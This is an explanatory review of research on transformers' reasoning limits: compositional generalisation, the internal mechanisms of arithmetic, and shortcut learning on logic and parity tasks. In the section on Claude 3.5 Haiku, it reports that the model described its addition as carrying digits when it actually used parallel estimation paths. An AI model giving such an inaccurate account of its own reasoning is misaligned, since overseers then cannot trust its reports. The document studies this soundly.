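Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, showed what checking every step can achieve. Their task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between three pegs, which takes over a million moves with 20 disks. They asked for one move at a time and sampled answers until one was k votes ahead of every other. If a single answer is correct with probability p and has only one wrong rival, the vote is correct with probability

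1 / (1 + ((1−p)/p)ᵏ).

For p = 0.99 and k = 4, the error rate is about one in 100 million moves. The system completed the puzzle without a mistake, so exponential decay is not a fixed limit on what language models can do. But a program around the model divided the puzzle into steps and kept track of them, so the result does not show that the model could follow the procedure by itself.

### When are two fragments interchangeable?

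A more basic problem with the idea of subgraph matching is that it doesn't specify what counts as a match. Gallagher (2024), in a commentary also titled *Faith and Fate*, asks what kind of approximate matching is meant. He also points out that changing how a transformer encodes the position of each digit allowed it to add much longer numbers than it had trained on, but helped much less with multiplication. If matching were a general limit on transformers, it is unclear why such a specific change would remove it for addition.

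Chang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*, give a definition precise enough to test. They consider tasks such as

f(x₁, x₂, x₃) = f₂(f₁(x₁, x₂), x₃),

where f₁ turns the first two symbols into an intermediate value and f₂ combines this value with the third symbol. The learner sees only the inputs and final answers. Suppose it has these five training examples:

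| Input | Answer |
|---|---|
| a b p | 1 |
| c d p | 1 |
| a b q | 4 |
| c d r | 2 |
| e f r | 2 |

The fragments *ab* and *cd* both give 1 before *p*, so perhaps they are interchangeable. The same goes for *cd* and *ef*, which both give 2 before *r*. To answer *efq*, which is not in the table, the learner can replace *ef* with *cd* and then *cd* with *ab*. This turns *efq* into *abq*, so the answer should be 4.

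Chang and colleagues call two fragments functionally k-equivalent if the training data contains both of them in at least k shared contexts and they give the same answer in every context they share. In the table, *ab* and *cd* are 1-equivalent but not 2-equivalent. The substitution graph has a point for every possible input, and a line joins two inputs if replacing a fragment with an equivalent one turns one input into the other. The k-coverage is the set of inputs that can be reached from a training example along these lines. Here the 1-coverage contains the five training examples and four new inputs: *abr*, *cdq*, *efp* and *efq*. The 2-coverage contains only the five examples. A higher k is safer because two fragments with different intermediate values can give the same answer in one context by chance.

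*ab* and *cd* are similar only in how they behave in the training data, and do not have to look alike the way 46+48 and 47+48 do. Coverage depends on the data alone, so before training anything, researchers can work out which new inputs a learner could reach by substitution.

To see whether transformers stay within this limit, Chang and colleagues trained models with GPT-2's architecture from scratch on tasks with 50 symbols. They filled the tables for f₁ and f₂ at random, which removed regularities that a model might exploit in addition, such as the order of the numbers, and left almost nothing to use except substitution. With 5,000 training examples, the 1-coverage already included every test input that combined familiar entries from the two tables. Yet even with 10,000 examples, the model quickly learned only the test inputs supported by many shared contexts. It learned those with few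 slowly, and some still lagged after 50,000 passes through the data. Accuracy on inputs outside the coverage stayed at chance, about one in 50. No learner could have done better on them, because nothing in the data reveals an unseen entry of a random table.

Inside the model, fragments with the same intermediate value came to have similar vectors, and the similarity was greater where there was more evidence that the fragments were equivalent. Replacing one of these vectors with the vector for a different intermediate value changed the final answer. The model therefore computes in two steps rather than just looking up similar examples, even though the training data never showed the intermediate step. But it can do this only for fragments that the data has shown to be equivalent.

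### How much data does substitution need?

Chang and colleagues also proved how many random examples it takes for the coverage to include every combination of familiar entries. For a two-step task with n symbols, the number grows as n to the power

c = 2.5 − 0.5/k,

ignoring logarithmic factors. The exponent is 2 for k=1 and 2.25 for k=2, and it approaches 2.5 as the learner requires more evidence. For k of 2 or more, the researchers also proved that some tasks cannot be covered with substantially fewer examples.

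A rough calculation gives the exponent above. There are n³ possible inputs, so a training set of N examples contains any given input with probability of about p = N/n³. Around n different pairs of symbols lead to each intermediate value, and the data has to link them all. A given third symbol appears with both of two such pairs with probability p², so the two pairs share np² contexts on average. When this number is small, they share at least k contexts with probability of roughly (np²)ᵏ. To be linked, each pair must share at least k contexts with at least one of its roughly n possible partners, so n(np²)ᵏ has to be around 1 or more. Solving for p and multiplying by n³ gives N, and with it the exponent.

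The theorem describes an ideal learner that relies only on substitution. To compare real models with it, the researchers increased the number of symbols from 50 to 200 and measured how many examples a model needed to reach 99% accuracy. The number of examples grew as the number of symbols to the power of 2.26, so doubling the symbols took almost five times as much data. They also tested two tasks that the theorem does not cover. The exponent was 2.43 when the model had to combine the results of two separate first steps, and 2.58 when the task had three steps in a row.

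These exponents were roughly the same for models with 68 million and 1.5 billion parameters. For the original two-step task, they ranged from 2.13 to 2.28. The exponent for the task with two separate first steps fell from 2.47 to 2.17. This might suggest that size helps a little, but each data requirement could be too high by up to a quarter, which is enough to shift an exponent by about 0.2. The match with the theorem is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the theorem allows any exponent from 2 to 2.5 and a real network has no fixed k.

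The stronger result is that a 20-fold increase in model size did little to reduce the amount of data needed. The table for f₁ alone has n² entries, so no learner, whether or not it uses substitution, could master such a task with far fewer than n² examples. A model could learn from far less data only if the task had some regularity to exploit.

### When one input acts by two routes

Substitution works much less well when the same input affects the answer in two ways. Chang and colleagues changed the two-step task so that x₂ also goes directly into the second step:

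f(x₁, x₂, x₃) = f₂(f₁(x₁, x₂), x₂, x₃).

Now *ab* and *cd* can replace each other only if f₁ gives the same value for both and *b* and *d* are the same symbol, because f₂ also receives the second symbol. With 50 symbols and random tables, a pair has about 50 others with the same intermediate value, but on average only about one of these also shares its second symbol. The researchers call this problem path ambiguity.

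Long multiplication has the same structure. The 7 in 7×49 multiplies both the 9 and the 4. Swapping the 7 and the 9 gives 9×47. The ones digits still multiply to 63, but the answer changes from 343 to 423. Column addition uses each digit only once, so replacing the 7 and 8 in 47+48 with 6 and 9 gives 46+49, and the answer is still 95. This might partly explain why better position encodings helped more with addition than with multiplication, although Chang and colleagues did not test arithmetic.

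On the task with two routes, the model did not generalise fully in normal training time, even when trained on 50,000 of about 61,000 possible combinations. Neither a 1.5-billion-parameter model nor Mamba, a different type of network, solved the problem. The original model did reach 96% accuracy after 36,000 passes through the data, so path ambiguity made learning very slow but not impossible.

Even then, the model had a separate representation of each intermediate value for each value of x₂, rather than a single shared one. Chang and colleagues regard this as a failure to find the true structure of the task, but the final answers do not determine that structure. One could rename the intermediate values differently for each x₂ and change the table for f₂ to match, without changing any answer. The slow learning is therefore better evidence of a limitation than the separate representations are.

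### What written steps repair

A model that writes down the intermediate value doesn't have to infer it from final answers. When Chang and colleagues trained models to do this, the exponent for the three-step task fell from 2.58 to 1.76. The exponents for tasks with two, three and five steps became almost the same, because each written value turns part of a long problem into a single lookup.

Path ambiguity remained a problem. Accuracy on the task with two routes improved but stayed below 100% under conditions that were sufficient for the ordinary two-step task. Once the model has written the intermediate value, it no longer needs x₁. The researchers suspect that the training data provides too little evidence of this, because it rarely includes different values of x₁ that lead to the same second step.

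Writing out intermediate steps also doesn't guarantee that a model can use a familiar operation in a new place. In *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2026), Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues trained small transformers to apply sequences of operations to strings of letters, such as sorting the letters, keeping only the vowels or picking the most common letter. They then tested the models on new sequences of the same operations. Accuracy fell as the operations' positions and neighbours differed more from those in training, both for models that wrote out each intermediate string and for models that gave only the final one.

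The models that gave only the final string also did well mainly when a new sequence had the same overall effect as one from training. For example, if the most common letter in a string is a vowel, keeping only the vowels and then picking the most common letter gives the same result as applying the two operations in the opposite order. A model that has learned one order can then get the other right without combining the operations itself. When Pruthi and colleagues made sure that no test sequence was equivalent to a training sequence, accuracy dropped almost to zero. They found a related effect in Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, which got better at predicting the output of programs after they added equivalent programs to its fine-tuning data.

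Many tests count a sequence of operations as new if it did not occur in training, even if a training sequence has the same effect. High scores on such tests are therefore weak evidence that a model can combine operations to do something it has not seen before.

### Two ways to go beyond coverage

Coverage limits a learner only if it relies entirely on substitution. Chang and colleagues propose two other kinds of generalisation that could take a model beyond that limit, and they designed their main experiments to exclude both.

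Some generalisation relies on algebraic properties of an operation, which random tables lack. A learner that has learned that addition is commutative can work out 48+47 from 47+48 without any other evidence about those numbers. One that has learned that an input never affects the answer can ignore that input even when its value did not occur in training. Such properties hold for all inputs, whereas functional equivalence holds only between fragments that the learner has seen.

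A model can also go beyond coverage by using the same operator in different positions. If f₁ and f₂ are the same function, anything the model learns about one also applies to the other. Standard transformers have different weights in each layer, so they may learn the same operation several times. Chang and colleagues cite earlier work in which transformers that shared weights between layers generalised better on tasks of this type. Column addition depends on this kind of reuse. Hu and colleagues withheld a square of sums when training a GPT-2 model, and the model seems to have achieved this reuse only in part.

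## What happens inside a language model when it does arithmetic?

Researchers can study how a model does arithmetic by examining its components while it processes a problem. Most of the models below answer in a single forward pass, without writing out any steps.

### Changing a model while it runs

Activation patching tests whether a component affects a model's answer by replacing the component's output with the output it gave for another problem. For example, researchers run the model on "226−68=" but use one component's output from "21+17=". If 158 then becomes less probable and 38 more probable, the component carries information that affects the answer. Ablation sets a component's output to zero or to its average over many problems. The average keeps what all arithmetic problems have in common, such as the need for a number after the equals sign, and removes what is specific to one problem.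 Researchers use both methods to find a model circuit, a subset of components that accounts for the model's behaviour on a task. The methods show which components matter but not how they compute the answer.

### Votes for 158

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues applied these methods to four language models, mainly Meta's Llama3-8B. This model represents each number up to 1,000 as a single token. A few parts of its attention layers copy information about the two numbers and the operation to the last position, the equals sign. Feed-forward layers in the second half of the network then produce the answer there.

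A feed-forward layer consists of thousands of units called neurons. When certain inputs activate a neuron, it adds its own fixed vector to the vector at that position, which raises the scores of some possible next tokens. One neuron in Llama3-8B is active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to even numbers, particular digits or two equal inputs.

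None of these patterns is enough on its own to identify 158, but together they can be enough. In the simplified example below, a plus means a neuron raises an answer's score. Only the first pattern comes from an actual neuron in the study.

| Pattern | 156 | 158 | 168 | 258 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result between 150 and 180 | + | + | + | |
| Result is even | + | + | + | + |
| Result ends in 8 | | + | + | + |
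| Result between 130 and 165 | + | + | | |
| Total votes | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 |

Nikankin and colleagues call this a bag of heuristics, meaning many independent partial rules whose small contributions add up to an answer. It differs from memorising sums because each neuron contributes to many problems. But neurons that respond to only one of the two numbers often don't make any particular answer more likely, and seem to prepare information for later layers.

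### How much do the heuristics explain?

When the researchers replaced everything outside the circuit with averages, the circuit preserved 96% of the model's performance, measured by the score of the correct answer. About 200 neurons (1.5%) in each later layer were enough to get the answers right. Roughly 45% of the important neurons for each operation were specific to it.

The researchers then compared the problems that activated each neuron most with the problems that fit each pattern. They counted an overlap of more than 60% as a match, and 91% of the important neurons matched at least one pattern. Because this threshold is fairly loose, a label such as "result between 150 and 180" only approximately describes what a neuron does.

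Switching off all the neurons of one type lowered accuracy on the problems that fit their pattern by an average of 29 points, from 95%. Accuracy on other problems generally fell less. Many answers survived, which makes sense because several patterns support each one. In a stricter test, the researchers predicted which neurons a problem would need from only its numbers and correct answer. Switching those off lowered accuracy far more than switching off the same number of other heuristic neurons. This is good evidence that the model uses the patterns.

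To find out why Llama3-8B still gets some problems wrong, Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 problems it solved with 50 it did not. On the unsolved problems, the neurons' combined support for the correct answer was slightly weaker. These problems had more matching neurons on average, so a shortage of heuristics was not the cause. The difference in support was small, and the comparison left out how strongly the neurons supported the wrong answers. In the table, 158 wins by one vote, so a little extra support for 168 could change the answer just as weaker support for 158 could.

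In versions of another model, Pythia-6.9B, saved during training, the heuristics already accounted for most of its arithmetic at the earliest stage when it performed well, so they do not seem to replace an earlier method. They developed gradually from there, without an abrupt change of the kind seen in grokking.

### Addition as rotation

The bag of heuristics doesn't explain how the network first estimates the result. A neuron can respond to results between 150 and 180 only if the network has already computed roughly what 226−68 is. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) proposes how models could do this for addition.

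Their proposal builds on research into modular addition (addition with remainders). In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues described a procedure, later named the Clock, by which small one-layer transformers solve this task. The network represents each number as an angle and adds the angles. On a 12-hour clock, 9 is at 270 degrees and 5 is at 150 degrees. Together they make 420 degrees, which is one full turn plus 60 degrees, so the answer is 2. A network can find the position of the sum from the positions of the two numbers using identities such as

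cos(α+β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β.

The Clock works for every pair of numbers, so it is a general algorithm for modular addition and does not rely on similarity to stored sums. Ziqian Zhong and colleagues found that some small transformers use a different procedure, which they called the Pizza.

Ordinary sums do not start again from zero, so one circle isn't enough. Kantamneni and Tegmark studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They found that the models' vector for a number n is approximately a fixed matrix multiplied by

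[n, cos(2πn/T), sin(2πn/T), …], with T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

The first entry places numbers along a straight line in increasing order. Each value of T adds a circle on which numbers return to the same point every T steps. The line and circles together are called a helix. The circle with T=10 represents the last digit, and the one with T=2 represents whether the number is even.

To add 47 and 48 on the circle with T=10, the final 7 is at 252 degrees and the final 8 is at 288 degrees. These angles add up to 540 degrees, which is the same position as 180 degrees, or a final 5. On the circle with T=100, the angles for 47 and 48 add up to 342 degrees, the position of 95. In principle, this circle could give the last two digits by itself, but neighbouring numbers on it are only 3.6 degrees apart, compared with 36 degrees on the circle with T=10, so a small error would change the answer. The straight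 line can distinguish 95 from 195, which have the same position on all four circles.

The straight line alone would be far too imprecise for addition. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a line to GPT-J's number vectors and tried to add numbers along it. The fit was almost perfect, but for sums below 100 this method was right less than 20% of the time, compared with more than 80% for GPT-J itself.

To check that GPT-J uses the helix, the researchers replaced the vector for one of the numbers with a version built from the formula. This had 86% of the effect of using the real vector. A helix fitted to the numbers in a random order had no such effect, so the formula's flexibility alone does not explain the result. The helix explained GPT-J's vectors less well on some other tasks, including integer division and multiplication by 1.5.

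In GPT-J, attention copies the helices for the two numbers to the last position. Feed-forward layers 14 to 18 build a helix for their sum, and later layers turn it into an answer. The researchers suspect that the network builds the sum's helix using trigonometric identities like the one above, but they could not find this calculation in the model. They therefore have good evidence of what goes into this step and what comes out, but not that the Clock procedure connects the two.

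### Does GPT-J add exactly?

GPT-J got 80.5% of the two-digit sums right, so its method is not a reliable algorithm. Of the wrong numbers it gave, 46% were exactly 10 too low and 28% were exactly 10 too high. Answers that were 10 too low were no more common in sums that needed a carry from the ones column, so a failure to carry probably doesn't explain them.

Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the problem lies in turning the helix into an answer. Many of the neurons involved raise the scores of numbers at regular intervals, often of 10, so a neuron that raises the score of 95 may also raise those of 85 and 105. The correct answer scores highest only if other neurons rule these out. This final stage works much like a bag of heuristics, even though the earlier stages look more like an algorithm.

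### Small models with a verified procedure

Some transformers add almost perfectly. In *Arithmetic in Transformers Explained*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2025) trained small models from scratch on addition, with one token per digit. Each model added numbers of one fixed length, from 5 to 15 digits, and most were more than 99.999% accurate.

The first digit of the answer is the hardest for such a model, because it can depend on a carry that starts at the other end of the sum. The models sort each column into one of three types. A column whose digits add up to 10 or more always produces a carry, one whose digits add up to 8 or less never does, and one whose digits add up to 9 does only if it receives a carry. In 47+58, the ones add up to 15 and the tens to 9, so the tens column passes on the carry it receives and the answer is 105. In 47+52, both columns add up to 9 and there is no carry to pass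 on, so the answer is 99.

Quirke and colleagues traced this procedure in a five-digit model by ablating its components one at a time and checking which digits and which kinds of sum went wrong. The model needed only 36 components, counting each part of a layer separately at each position. All fifteen two-layer addition models they checked contained the same basic procedure. An earlier one-layer model was about 99% accurate but failed when a carry had to pass through several columns, as in 77778+22222. Long chains of carries are rare in random sums, so a random test would have made that model look nearly perfect.

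These results show that transformers can learn an exact procedure for addition, at least for numbers of a fixed length. They are weaker evidence of what language models learn from ordinary text, because the researchers gave their models an unlimited supply of sums and deliberately added rare cases, including long chains of carries. Separate digit tokens also made columns easy to identify. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that language models that process numbers digit by digit might work differently from those they studied.

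### Two paths to 36+59

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 without writing out its steps. The model uses several paths in parallel. One estimates the total, and another works out its last digit. The estimate is close to 92, and 6+9 ends in 5, so the answer is 95.

The paths are partly separate. When the researchers suppressed the model's representation of the final 6, it answered 98, changing the last digit but not the tens digit. The component that links 6 and 9 to a final 5 was also active in very different texts, including one where it helped predict a journal volume's year from the volume's number and the journal's founding year. This memorised fact about single digits works in so many settings that it is close to one of the unit rules of column addition.

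When asked how it got 95, however, the model said it had added the ones, carried the 1 and then added the tens. Anthropic suggests the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations written by people but had to develop its own way of doing it. A model's description of its method is therefore poor evidence of how it produced an immediate answer. The tracing captures only a fraction of the model's computation, though, and some of what it shows may come from the tools rather than the model.

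### Do these accounts conflict?

These accounts overlap. Nikankin and colleagues would call a neuron that is active when a sum ends in 5 a heuristic, while Kantamneni and Tegmark would say the same neuron reads the circle with T=10. Both groups studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, so they were probably describing many of the same neurons. Claude 3.5 Haiku's two paths are also consistent with these accounts, since the straight line and the largest circle would give a rough total and the smaller circles would give the last digit.

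The two accounts differ on what happens before the neurons' contributions to the answer are combined. If the heuristics are independent, each has to detect its own pattern in the two numbers. If the Clock account is right, the model first builds a single representation of the sum, and the neurons then extract different properties from it. In that case, changing the representation should shift all their contributions together towards the same new answer.

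GPT-J fits the Clock account fairly well. When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the vector at the last position with a helix for the correct sum, the model's output shifted strongly towards that answer. The effect was weaker in Llama3.1-8B, the most accurate of their three models, and they think this model probably uses other methods as well. Some of the neurons that Nikankin and colleagues found in Llama3-8B also have patterns unlike those in GPT-J. Different models may therefore rely on a shared representation to different degrees. The verified procedure for carrying does not contradict either account, because it comes from models that were trained very differently.

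### Do the same neurons work for words and code?

If arithmetic neurons responded only to the surface form of a problem, a model would need different neurons for "226−68=" and for a story about someone who has 226 apples and gives away 68. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) tested this in three Llama models by presenting the same calculations as symbols, word problems and Python code. Accuracy depended heavily on the format, with Llama-3-8B solving 97% of the multiplication problems in code, 75% in symbols and 65% in words.

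Even so, many of the most important neurons were the same in all three formats. Switching off these shared neurons quickly ruined the model's arithmetic, while switching off the same number of random neurons had little effect. The model could add and subtract almost as well as normal with only 100 to 500 shared neurons kept per layer, as long as the earlier layers and attention were intact. So the heuristics respond to something more abstract than the wording of a problem.

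Naganna and colleagues then looked at calculations that a model got right when they were written in code or words but wrong when they were written in symbols. They copied the activity of the shared neurons from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction, and 80% to 85% in multiplication. They conclude that most failures happen because the shared neurons are in the wrong state, rather than because the model uses a different circuit.

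The second half of that conclusion is better supported than the first. The copied activity comes from late layers at the last position, where the model has already largely worked out the answer. Copying it may simply transfer the correct answer, which would repair the output whatever went wrong earlier, even if the model had misread the problem. The experiment still shows that the formats share the final stage of the calculation.

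On average, only 31% of the neurons had exactly the same pattern labels in all three formats, although the labels overlapped considerably. The share was 54% for addition and between 20% and 25% for the other operations. A neuron's role may depend on the format, or the labels may be too crude to describe it.

### When is a sum of heuristics an algorithm?

Partial rules can give exact answers when combined. Suppose a model estimates a total and separately works out its last digit, then chooses the number nearest its estimate that ends in that digit. This always gives the right answer if the estimate is less than 5 away from the true total. For 36+59, any estimate from 91 to 99 leads to 95. If the estimate is further off, the answer will typically be wrong by 10, which is also GPT-J's most common numerical error.

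Such a method therefore counts as an algorithm if its parts are accurate enough for every valid input, even if they don't look like school arithmetic. The range of valid inputs matters too, because a method can be exact for all two-digit sums and still fail on longer numbers. For five-digit sums, the estimate would still have to be within 5 of a total that may exceed 100,000. Otherwise the model would need extra rules, which column addition does not, for the middle digits. The models tested by Dziri and colleagues tended to get these digits wrong in multiplication.

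Comparing quantities with units is a simpler case in which the difference between an exact sum and a heuristic one is easy to see. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, asked seven models questions such as whether 110 cm or 1.2 m is larger. For numbers r₁ and r₂ with units of size s₁ and s₂, the first quantity is larger whenever

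(log r₁ − log r₂) + (log s₁ − log s₂) > 0.

The first bracket compares the numbers and the second compares the units. For 110 cm and 1.2 m, the brackets are about 1.96 and −2. Their sum is slightly negative, so 1.2 m is slightly larger. A model that added the two brackets accurately would always identify the larger length.

The models did well when the total was far from zero, but their accuracy fell sharply when it was close. Small random errors in an exact calculation could produce this pattern. To test that explanation, Sasaki and colleagues tried to predict how strongly a model preferred one answer. For Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the exact total explained 69% of the variation in preferences between metric lengths, but only 2% when the quantities were nearly equal. Two facts alone, which number was larger and which unit was larger, explained 82% overall and 76% in the close cases. Random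 errors would not be so predictable, so the model seems to compare the numbers and the units only coarsely.

The researchers also altered the parts of the model's vectors that represent the two differences, and its answers changed as expected more often than when they altered representations of the quantities on a common scale. This is evidence that the model uses the differences, but not that it uses them coarsely, because the researchers calculated the expected answers with the exact formula, which depends on the same two differences. The evidence for a heuristic comes from the model's systematic errors in close comparisons.

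## What do transformers learn from Boolean logic problems?

Rough estimates can help with arithmetic but not with Boolean logic, where every value is either true or false. A model can still answer a logic problem without reasoning if some feature of the problem correlates with its answer. In *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) tested whether this happens with BERT, a transformer that Google released in 2018.

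Each of their problems lists some facts about Alice and some if-then rules, then asks whether another statement about her follows. Suppose Alice is happy and careful, and the rules are:

- If happy and careful, then tidy.
- If tidy, then punctual.
- If punctual and rich, then famous.

Forward chaining solves such problems by repeatedly applying every rule whose conditions are all on the list of facts and adding the conclusions to the list. The first step adds "tidy" and the second adds "punctual". The third rule never applies, because "rich" is never on the list. So "punctual" is true and "famous" is false, where "false" only means that it does not follow from the facts and rules. The problems had up to 30 adjectives and 120 rules, and took up to six steps to solve. The adjectives were arbitrary labels, so knowing their meanings did not help.

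### Same problems, different sampling

Zhang and colleagues generated problems in two ways. In the rule-priority method, they picked facts and rules at random and used forward chaining to find the answer. In the label-priority method, they first decided at random which statements would be true, then picked facts and rules that fitted. Both methods can produce every possible problem, and forward chaining solves them all. BERT's accuracy nevertheless depended heavily on which method had produced its training data:

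| Training data | Test data | 0 steps | 2 steps | 4 steps | 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-priority | Rule-priority | 99.9% | 99.7% | 98.3% | 95.5% |
| Rule-priority | Label-priority | 99.8% | 99.3% | 90.4% | 57.3% |
| Label-priority | Label-priority | 100% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.0% |
| Label-priority | Rule-priority | 97.3% | 53.0% | 59.5% | 69.2% |

When BERT was trained on both kinds of data, it did well on both, but its accuracy fell to 55.2% on six-step problems from a variant of the label-priority data in which statements tended to have more alternative proofs.

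BERT is large enough to do better. Zhang and colleagues set its weights by hand so that the first layer reads the problem and each later layer carries out one step of forward chaining. This version solved every problem and could handle up to ten steps. But training may not find such weights, or even keep them. *Beyond Statistical Learning* (György, Lattimore and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 result by Guy Van den Broeck, one of Zhang's co-authors, that further training on examples could make a transformer inexact even if it started with weights that solved a logic problem exactly.

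### The number of rules as a clue

Adding a rule can never make a provable statement unprovable, but it may provide a new way to prove a statement. Problems with more rules are therefore more likely to have the answer "true". In the rule-priority data, the answer was "true" for half of the problems with 38 rules and 93% of those with 80. Having more facts also makes "true" more likely, while longer rules make it less likely, because a rule with more conditions is less likely to apply.

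Zhang and colleagues tested whether BERT used the number of rules in a problem to predict the answer. They made a balanced version of the rule-priority data in which, for problems with up to 80 rules, the number of rules did not predict the answer. On six-step problems, the original BERT scored 95.5% on the original data and 88.3% on the balanced data. Training BERT on the balanced data raised its score on the label-priority problems from 57.3% to 68.1%.

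The researchers conclude that the original model was counting rules, or doing something close to it. The drop could have another cause, because balancing also makes problems with many rules and the answer "false" more common. These were rare before, and a model could do badly on them because it had seen few of them. But forward chaining would solve them as easily as any others, so the model was not using it reliably. Balancing also recovered less than a third of the accuracy lost on label-priority problems, so the number of rules was at most part of the explanation.

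Removing every such clue this way is impractical. If a share q of the problems with some feature are true, and q is more than half, balancing them means discarding true problems until only a share 2(1−q) of the original set remains. To end up with as many problems as before, one has to generate

1 / (2(1−q))

times as many. Among problems with 15 facts and an average rule length of about 2.7, 97.5% were true, which requires 20 times as much data. Among those that also had exactly 58 rules, 99.1% were true, which requires 56 times as much. There are countless other combinations of features, and some are even more lopsided. However, this calculation only applies to filtering randomly generated problems. Researchers can avoid much of the cost by constructing matched pairs of problems that look almost the same but have different answers.

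### Correlates and smooth functions

BERT mistakenly relied on the number of rules because of a pattern in its training data. Other researchers claim that transformers, whatever their training data, are biased towards smooth functions, whose output rarely changes when one input bit changes. This bias and the pattern in the data could each occur without the other, but they could also reinforce each other. Adding one rule barely changes the number of rules, so a learner biased towards smooth functions might readily learn to rely on it.

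The parity of a bit string is whether it has an odd or even number of ones. If all bit strings are equally likely, knowing every bit except one gives no information about parity. A transformer therefore has no partial clue to exploit, so reliance on partial clues can't explain a failure to learn parity.

The usual measure of smoothness is average sensitivity,

as(f) = (1/2ⁿ) Σₓ s(f, x),

where s(f, x) counts the single-bit flips that change the output of f on the string x, and the sum covers all 2ⁿ strings of n bits. For parity the average is n, the highest possible. Majority outputs 1 if more than half of the bits are ones. With three bits, no single flip changes the majority of 000 or 111. For each of the other six strings, two flips do. In 110, for example, flipping either 1 changes the majority, but flipping the 0 does not. The average is therefore (6×2)/8 = 1.5, half of parity's 3.

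For majority with an odd number of bits n, flipping one bit can change the output only if the numbers of 1s and 0s differ by one. Counting the strings where this holds gives an average sensitivity close to √(2n/π). With 25 bits this is about 4, compared with 25 for parity. A function that returns the first bit has an average sensitivity of 1 at any length.

### Why parity is hard to find

Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, argue that weights for highly sensitive functions exist but are hard to reach. Attention mixes information from many positions, so in a long string a single bit usually has only a small effect on the result. For parity, that small effect has to reverse the answer. A transformer can magnify it through layer normalisation, a step that rescales each vector to a standard size. Hahn and Rofin proved that

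C · E[B²] ≥ as(f)/√(n log n) − H/n,

where C grows with the size of the weights, B measures how much layer normalisation magnifies differences, E is the average over all strings, and H is the number of attention heads (parallel copies of attention) in each layer. For parity, the right-hand side keeps growing as strings get longer, so the network needs ever larger weights or ever more magnification. For majority and the first bit, it does not grow.

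A network that relies on so much magnification is fragile, because a slight change to its weights changes the magnification and therefore the answers. Hahn and Rofin measure this as sharpness, the average squared change in output after a small random change to the weights. They proved that, with outputs coded as 1 and −1, sharpness on very long strings is at least about as(f)/n, the function's average sensitivity divided by the string length, minus a term that is tiny for wide networks. For parity this bound is close to 1, however small the change to the weights. For majority it is about √(2/(πn)), which shrinks towards zero as strings get longer. Weights that compute parity are therefore isolated points, surrounded by weights that compute something much less sensitive.

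Training moves the weights in small steps and tends to end in flatter regions, so it should rarely find these points. This is plausible but not proved, because the theorem describes the space of weights, not the path training takes through it. The theorem applies in the limit of very long strings, and to transformers in which every position can read every other, unlike GPT-style models.

Hahn and Rofin's experiments, which trained transformers on strings of 4 to 30 bits, fit the theory at these much shorter lengths. Sharpness increased steadily with length for parity, while for majority and the first bit it was orders of magnitude lower and hardly increased. With 25 bits, sharpness jumped when the network learned parity. The measurements include only successful training runs, so they also show that transformers can learn parity at these lengths.

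In another experiment, Hahn and Rofin trained transformers on random functions of ten bits, using 128 to 512 of the 1,024 possible strings. When the networks filled in the answers for the remaining strings, the resulting functions were less sensitive than the true ones. New networks trained on these complete, less sensitive functions ended up in flatter regions of the loss landscape than networks trained on the true functions, as the theory predicts.

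*Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (2026) proves that a one-layer transformer cannot compute parity on long strings, because the transformer's average sensitivity grows little faster than √n. It also gives weights that let a four-layer transformer compute parity. Deeper transformers can therefore compute parity, so the difficulty is in learning the weights. This fits the finding by Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, that small transformers fail to fit even their training data on parity.

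### How far does the bias explain success and failure?

*Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues, 2022) compared transformers with LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads a string one symbol at a time. With random weights and no training, transformers computed less sensitive functions than LSTMs did. The same was true after the researchers trained both to fit random labels on 1,000 strings of 40 bits. Both started with functions of low sensitivity and moved towards more sensitive ones, but the transformers stopped earlier.

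They then trained both on the parity of 40-bit strings. LSTMs learned it easily, as expected of a network that can keep a running total, but transformers failed. On "sparse parity", where only four of the 40 bits counted towards the answer, transformers learned the task even when up to 20% of the training labels were wrong, while LSTMs fitted the training data but did no better than chance on new strings. Sparse parity over four bits has an average sensitivity of only 4, so the transformers' success fits a bias towards smooth functions.

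But Bhattamishra and colleagues say that the bias does not directly explain the transformers' success. They also report two results that don't fit the pattern. Transformers and LSTMs did about equally well on similar tasks with strings of varying length, and transformers did not learn less sensitive functions when trained to judge whether a text was positive or negative. Transformers also failed on sparse parity when the answer depended on five of 100 bits.

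The distribution of the inputs also matters, as *Data Shifts Hurt CoT* (2025) explains for sparse parity. Suppose the answer is the parity of two bits hidden among many others, and every bit is 1 only 10% of the time. When one of the two relevant bits is 1, the parity is odd 90% of the time, and when it is 0, the parity is odd 10% of the time. The irrelevant bits don't correlate with the answer, so a learner can find the relevant ones one at a time. If ones and zeros are equally common, the relevant bits don't individually correlate with the answer either, and standard training methods learn very slowly when the answer depends on many bits, even though the function is equally sensitive in both cases. Correlations in the data help the learner find the correct function here, whereas the correlation between the number of rules and the answer led BERT away from it.

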